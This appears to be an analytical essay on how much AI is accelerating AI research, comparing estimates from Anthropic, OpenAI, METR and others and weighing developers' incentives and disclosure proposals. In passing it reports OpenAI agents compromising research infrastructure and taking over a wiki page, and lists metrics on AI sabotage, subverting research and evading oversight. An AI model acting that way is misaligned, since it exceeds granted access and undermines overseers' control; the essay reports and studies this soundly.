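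For METR's estimate, only the acceleration that comes from AI should count. That share is 80% of a doubling on a log scale, which gives a multiplier of 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

| Estimate | As published | Serial labor speedup | Overall progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll for AI 2027, 2024 to 2025 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.13 |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 1.13 | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Amodei, August 2025 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
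| AI Futures Project, January 2026 | 1.8 | 1.26 | 1.09 |
| Greenblatt, January 2026 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.10 |
| Amodei, February 2026 | 1.15 to 1.2 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 1.15 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | 4 | 4, if taken literally | 1.75 |
| Greenblatt, early April 2026 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 1.15 |
| Greenblatt, after Mythos | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.18 |
| Todd, spring 2026 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Kokotajlo, mid-2026 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.23 |
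| Kwa, July 2026 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.44 |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Just under 2 | Just under 3.5 or 5.3 | Just under 1.67 or 2 |
| METR, November 2026 | 2 | 3.9 | 1.74 |
| Cotra, November 2026 | 4 to 10 | 4 to 10 | 1.75 to 2.7 |
| Anthropic staff, fall 2026 | 12 | 12, if taken literally | 2.95 |

Anthropic's August estimate has two values because "research" could mean algorithmic progress or all progress. The phrase "well short of" a doubling implies only that the labor speedup is below 5.3.

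Converting the staff figures isn't really legitimate, because people were estimating their own output, perhaps only on core projects, and the formula requires a figure for everything the whole technical staff does. Time savings on particular tasks are even less suitable. In Epoch AI's analysis of OpenAI's Codex code, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours by hand, up from 2% a year earlier. Converting that into a labor speedup would require knowing what the extra work was worth.

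### Disagreements that disappear

Between February and April 2026, Amodei, Greenblatt and Todd published figures from 1.15 to 1.75. When converted to the labor scale, these figures all fall between 1.45 and 1.6. A chief executive's estimate of a 15% to 20% speedup is therefore practically the same as an outside researcher's estimate of 60%.

The estimates aren't independent, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Todd relied on Greenblatt, and Kokotajlo's later figure draws on Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all research labor. Amodei's figure is the most independent, and he had internal data that the others lacked, but he offered the figure as a guess.

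Most of the gap between Amodei's estimate of 15% to 20% and his staff's median answer that February, that AI had doubled their output, exists because the two figures measure different quantities. If AI had doubled staff output, overall progress would have been only about 1.3 times as fast.

The same goes for the labor speedup that would double progress, which Kwa puts at about 3.5 and Greenblatt at 5.3. Both figures come from Greenblatt's formula, but Kwa's is for doubling algorithmic progress alone. Kwa compares it with Anthropic's threshold, which covers all progress, so on Greenblatt's numbers Anthropic was further from the threshold than Kwa suggests.

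AI 2027's early figures don't fit as well. Its multiplier of 1.21 for August 2025 represents a much larger gain than the 1.075 that Amodei's 5% implies. The forecasters have since lowered their estimate for the scenario's starting point.

### Self-reports and the value of extra code

Even after conversion, the March 2026 staff poll's labor speedup of 4 is still about two and a half times what Amodei, Greenblatt and Todd believed that spring.

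Greenblatt suggests that an employee could report a speedup of 4 in good faith by confusing two measures. One is how many times as long people's current work would take without AI. He guesses this might be 3 to 20, partly because people now do tasks they wouldn't otherwise have had the skills for. The other is serial speedup, which he puts at 1.6 for engineering and which that shift in tasks doesn't inflate.

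Patel put the problem to Amodei, citing METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower. Amodei answered that the gain inside Anthropic was "really unambiguous", because commercial pressure left no time for only feeling productive and the company could see the results in its model launches. Launches do show fast progress, but they also reflect more chips and staff. Amodei's own figure was well below what his employees reported, so he must have discounted their answers too.

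The gap between Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates is also real. For early 2026, when code output per person at Anthropic was 5.8 times its old level, Kwa's method gives a labor speedup of 2.4, against Greenblatt's 1.55. Kwa's formula would produce Greenblatt's number if only about 40% of that code were worth counting, which is plausible. If AI code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, as METR's first trial suggested, removing the excess leaves about 55% of it, and discarding a quarter of the remainder leaves about 40%. Greenblatt thinks AI code is often sloppier and less well understood, though he adds that this does little harm in much AI research.

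### The role of compute

By November the main uncertainty had moved from the value of code to the role of compute. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, but experiment compute might still explain part of it. If Tadepalli is right that AI's contribution includes a lot of extra spending on experiments, labor accounts for perhaps 44% of the acceleration instead of 80%, and the labor speedup behind METR's finding drops from 3.9 to 2.2.

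The exponent matters more here than it did in the spring because converting progress to labor magnifies any error, while the reverse conversion shrinks it, since a large change in S moves overall progress only a little. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, METR's finding implies labor speedups of 2.9 and 12, respectively. The speedup of 12 happens to match what Anthropic's staff now report, but choosing the exponent afterward could produce nearly any match.

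METR's measurement is also uncertain because it depends on which developers' models are included. With models from all developers, progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before, which would make the labor speedup about 2. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference: either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

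Cotra suggests that the labor speedup may now be about 10, above the 4 to 9 range, because of diminishing returns, though she calls this very uncertain. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to hold the new pace. In Greenblatt's formula, a speedup of 10 makes overall progress 2.7 times as fast as people alone would manage today. If the visible pace is only double the old one, people alone would now be making algorithmic progress at about 70% of their former rate. Such a large drop in a year isn't absurd if the company has just gone through two years' worth of ideas.

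A labor speedup of 10 would also be far ahead of earlier forecasts. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the AI Futures Project's model projected a tenfold serial speedup in May 2030, and only for coding.

### The trend

Several people have estimated the same speedup more than once, so we can compare how fast their estimates grow without deciding which level is correct. The natural quantity to track is the gain, which is the speedup minus 1. A rise in the speedup from 1.5 to 2 doubles the gain, from 0.5 to 1.

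| Estimates | Speedup | Period | Doubling time of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, overall progress | 1.05 to between 1.15 and 1.2 | Aug 2025 to Feb 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Kwa's formula, labor | 1.6 to 2.8 | Late 2025 to second quarter of 2026 | About 4 months |
| Greenblatt, engineering | 1.4 to 1.6 | Jan to Apr 2026 | About 5 months |
| Anthropic staff, output | 1.25 to 4 | Sep 2025 to Apr 2026 | About 2 months |
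| Anthropic staff, output | 4 to 12 | Mar to fall 2026 | About 4 months |

All of these estimates fall between three and five months, except the one from the first pair of staff surveys. That pair is the least reliable, because Anthropic drew the September answers from its 30 heaviest Claude Code users and the later ones from 130 volunteers. AI Futures Project raises the two-month figure to about 3.5 months to allow for Mythos Preview being an unusually large jump. Kokotajlo estimates five months, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt.

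If employees always report three times the real gain, the reported and real gains have the same doubling time. But the exaggeration may grow each year, because better AI lets people do more work that they would never have done by hand, which inflates self-reports and code counts. The true doubling time is therefore probably somewhat longer than the staff figures suggest.

Anthropic's statements about its own threshold have moved in the same direction. In April the company said it was "well short of" a doubling, and in August it said it had not reached one "yet". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already met the threshold. By November, as Cotra notes, Anthropic was warning investors in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

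The trend also connects the spring estimates to the fall ones. With a doubling time of five months, Greenblatt's 1.55 for April becomes about 2.3 by October, close to the 2.2 that METR's finding implies if Tadepalli is right about compute. Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter becomes about 4, close to the 3.9 that the finding implies on METR's own attribution. Neither match is strong evidence, because the five-month doubling time is a guess. But on these figures, the gap between Greenblatt's and Kwa's estimates, which looks large at any one date, amounts to about six months of growth.

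## How far to trust developers' claims

Most recent estimates depend on information that AI companies chose to release. The companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate the multiplier.

### Reasons to exaggerate and to understate

A high multiplier suggests that a company is pulling ahead of its rivals. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June 2026, while it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion (Fortune, 2026). In November it made the same case in a video for investors, part of which Willison (2026) transcribed. As an example of Anthropic's progress, the video says that supporting a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months, but that Mythos got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help. The saving is probably large, but the comparison overstates the model's contribution, because Anthropic already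 had years of practice with three other families of chips.

*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the analyst Michael Spencer as saying that the latest huge early funding rounds went to startups focused on self-improvement. Chan and colleagues expect leading companies to publicize efficiency gains to advertise their products and attract staff, and companies that are behind to keep quiet.

Some outside researchers therefore discount the claims. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were all joining a "hype train", according to Scientific American. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School saw some marketing in Anthropic's account, but also "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Sincere people can be wrong, especially if they already expect a takeoff and interpret ambiguous evidence as the start of one.

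A company can also benefit from reporting a low figure, which keeps it below thresholds that call for stronger safeguards and gives rivals less information about how well its methods work. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could understate automation for fear of government intervention. Individual researchers might also play down AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations.

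Companies have an incentive to make their models look impressive and another to stay below their thresholds. They can satisfy both with true statements by choosing which quantities to publish. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in staff output, which serves the first incentive, and less than a doubling of progress, which serves the second. The two figures are compatible, so publishing both isn't evidence of bad faith, but someone who hears only one will get the wrong impression.

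### The case for believing developers

Only the developers can see how their researchers use unreleased models, what their experiments cost and which ideas worked, so anyone who dismisses everything the developers publish has very little evidence left.

Developers have also disclosed embarrassing mistakes and setbacks. In September, OpenAI revealed that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also admitted that it doesn't know how to reach full self-improvement safely. Anthropic published examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, some of them after asking it to check its facts. In another, the model confidently gave two contradictory explanations of how Anthropic's API works before the user asked it to run a test.

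These admissions are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that evidence had emerged days earlier that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had failed to disclose. Anthropic's examples of mistakes also supported its conclusion that the model was below the threshold. Companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate their progress, so almost any admission helps them with some audience.

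Checking whether companies keep their promises is more useful. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic promised to publish more detailed information about how AI tools had sped up its work. Anthropic has so far kept that promise. Its June essay included previously unreleased internal data, and in September it published the snapshot of its compute allocation.

### Early claims about Mythos Preview

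Anthropic followed up on early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than claimed or different. In some cases, the full timeline also made it less clear who deserved the credit.

Anthropic deserves credit for correcting these claims before publishing them. The episode is also a good reason to be skeptical of any discovery that a company attributes to a model it has only just started using. But Anthropic didn't publish how many claims there were or how much it reduced each one, so outsiders can't estimate how much such claims are typically overstated.

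Anthropic had checked only the positive claims, and it did something similar in its survey about Opus 4.6. Five of the 16 respondents initially thought the model had at least some chance of replacing an entry-level researcher within three months. After contacting those five, Anthropic reported that no respondent believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

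The form could also have biased answers downward. Its title included the safety level that Anthropic was trying to rule in or out, and the questions in the main table were about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, so people who thought replacement was just under 50% likely gave the same answer as people who thought it was impossible.

Checking only one kind of answer can bias a survey even if every correction is right. Suppose 20 of 100 employees overrate a model, 20 underrate it by the same amount and the rest judge it correctly, so the average is accurate. If the company re-interviews only the 20 who gave high answers and they correct themselves, the average becomes too low. A low estimate helps prevent exaggerated advertising, but it is more dangerous than a high one when the company uses the survey to decide whether it needs stronger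 safeguards.

### OpenAI's research intern

In the fall of 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It then defined the term and did the measurements itself, and on September 6 it announced that it had succeeded "according to our measurements".

OpenAI doesn't seem to have shortened the tasks to meet its deadline. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) described the intern in March as handling tasks that would take a person a few days, and OpenAI used the same length in September. However, Heaven called the intern "autonomous", while OpenAI's final definition covers well-defined tasks "under human direction". The goal may not have changed, since an intern can take directions and still work alone, but the later wording allows for more help.

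The definition also doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed, so a system that finished one multi-day task in 20 could meet it. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, according to the company's November follow-up. If a three-day task were like three such tasks in a row, the agents would complete about 4% of three-day tasks unaided (0.35³). Real tasks don't divide so neatly, and human interns get help too, but these figures don't show that the agents are reliable over several days.

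Three days after the announcement, Lehane (2026) made a narrower claim on OpenAI's behalf in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writing that agents can perform "some tasks" that would take skilled researchers several days. This is easy to believe, but the word "intern" suggests a much stronger claim, that a research team could use the system in place of a junior colleague.

News coverage can exaggerate a company's claims further. Kahn wrote that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day of human work, but OpenAI had measured how long the agents ran, not what they produced. He also reported that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments, but according to OpenAI, only one team had.

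### Forecasts with dates

Very few of the forecasts developers have made about automated research are old enough to score. Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code was off by most of a year even at his own company. OpenAI met its deadline for an AI research intern, but it judged the result itself. Two cases are too few to establish a track record. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said an automated AI researcher was "a few years away", which is too vague to score.

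Two forecasts for 2028 are more specific. Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a more than 60% chance that, by the end of that year, an AI system asked to make a better version of itself could do so entirely on its own. Anyone will be able to recognize this if it happens in public, although its not happening wouldn't by itself refute a 60% forecast. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Kahn describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could make this goal much easier to judge by publishing the test tasks and required success rate now and having someone else grade the results.

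### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic credits human research for the jump at Mythos Preview but withheld the details. Such secrecy will be hard to avoid, since a company usually has to describe an idea to prove who came up with it.

METR suggests in *How much has discovery accelerated?* that companies may also be hiding faster efficiency gains. Anthropic calls such gains "compute multipliers" and told investors that its pace of discovering them gives it an advantage that is hard to copy. A 4x multiplier lets the company train the same model with 25 units of compute instead of 100.

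A dated list of these gains would directly measure algorithmic progress, the numerator of the research progress multiplier. For instance, four gains of 1.5x in one year would make training about five times more efficient. Eight such gains the next year would make it a further 26 times more efficient, which is twice the pace on a log scale. Outsiders would still have to find out how much of the speedup came from AI. Anthropic's video explains how the gains multiply, but the excerpts that Willison published don't list any.

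Testing public models doesn't fully solve the problem, because companies' own researchers use stronger ones and the public versions may also have restrictions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it weakened the model's help with certain requests about frontier AI development, such as designing AI chips, by altering users' prompts and other methods. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic had announced the policy in the model's system card, but users couldn't tell when it applied to them. After an outcry from researchers, the company made the restriction visible. Under the original policy, an outsider could have run a careful trial of how much Fable 5 speeds up AI research and gotten a low result without knowing that the restriction had caused it.

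### Fourteen things to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Companies would have to collect most of them, since the information is internal. The paper also suggests work for outside groups, such as designing surveys, and for governments, which could receive sensitive figures confidentially. Each metric has weaknesses that a company could exploit:

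| Metric | Who could collect it | How a company could skew it |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tests | Companies, outside testers | Train on leaked questions, or publish only good results |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Companies, outside researchers | Choose tasks that favor one group |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Companies | Use sabotage that is easy to spot |
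| Tests for misaligned behavior | Companies, outside testers | Train models to pass the tests |
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score | Companies | Choose benchmarks with unusually large or small gains |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | Companies, with outside survey designers | Ask leading questions, or recheck only some answers |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Companies, reporting to governments | Count few decisions as high-stakes |
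| How researchers spend their time | Companies, with outside software | Use categories too broad to show changes |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Companies | Define defects narrowly, or count a quick glance as a review |
| AI attempts to subvert research | Companies, reporting to governments | Look less carefully |
| Number of researchers and spread of performance | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Change who counts as a researcher |
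| How compute is divided among activities | Companies, outside estimators, governments | Move agents' work into another category |
| Compute's share of research spending | Companies, reporting to governments | Count product costs as research |
| What AI may do without human approval | Companies | Write strict rules, then grant exceptions freely |

Chan and colleagues consider test scores and staff surveys the least sensitive to publish. They place the division of compute and AI's role in major decisions among the most sensitive. They also note that companies may volunteer good results for marketing, so the figures companies release most willingly are also some of the easiest to make look good.

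Collecting several metrics makes it harder to mislead people. Suppose a company reports survey results showing that AI makes its staff only 1.2 times as productive, but also reports that internal agents use a third of its research compute and that its researchers spend half their day reviewing the agents' work. Either the company is wasting a lot of money or the 1.2 figure is too low, and an auditor would know to ask about the discrepancy. If the company reported only the survey, nobody would notice the conflict.

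Most of the metrics describe automation that has already happened, and they could miss a sudden change. If people's only remaining task were choosing the direction of research, automating it might speed up progress enormously while barely changing the metrics.

### Outside reviewers

METR's review of the February risk report shows how outside checking can work and what limits it. METR received unpublished material in March, sent Anthropic its objections and a draft, and published the review two months after starting it. Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information or veto the whole review, but did neither. It let METR say publicly that the review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if nothing had appeared. In future, METR wants companies to control only redactions. That would be better, because a reviewer that needs a company's permission to publish has a reason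 to soften its criticism.

METR has already used a stronger arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which it tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which unpublished evidence METR disclosed but, according to METR, they had no editorial control. METR also stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The report was about AI agents acting against their developers, but the same arrangement would suit measurements of research speed.

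Outside reviews are still voluntary. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could have requested one for the August report but hadn't. METR later reviewed the section on automated research.

### Making disclosure compulsory

California already requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally. But Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* points out that current laws provide no way to verify that companies follow their safety plans. Similarly, investors would have much less reason to trust financial statements if no outside auditor checked them.

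OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal system that would go further. Developers would have to report how they track progress toward self-improvement and share "appropriate" measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI would certify independent assessors, who would periodically check those measurements using CAISI's methods. In September, OpenAI also endorsed California bills to designate independent assessors and set standards for AI auditors.

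OpenAI has its own reasons to want such a law, which would override state laws on the same risks and let CAISI recommend safeguards but not block a model's release. Every company would also have to disclose the same things, so none would put itself at a disadvantage by being open. That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure, even if OpenAI benefits. The proposal's larger weakness is that companies could redact trade secrets from their public reports, and the best evidence about who or what caused an advance is often a trade secret. Assessors would therefore need to see the unredacted reports.

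The order of these steps also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the proposal for listing obligations without explaining what must be in place for them to work. OpenAI itself acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward self-improvement. Until they do, an assessor could confirm that a company calculated its figure correctly, but the company would still choose which figure to calculate.
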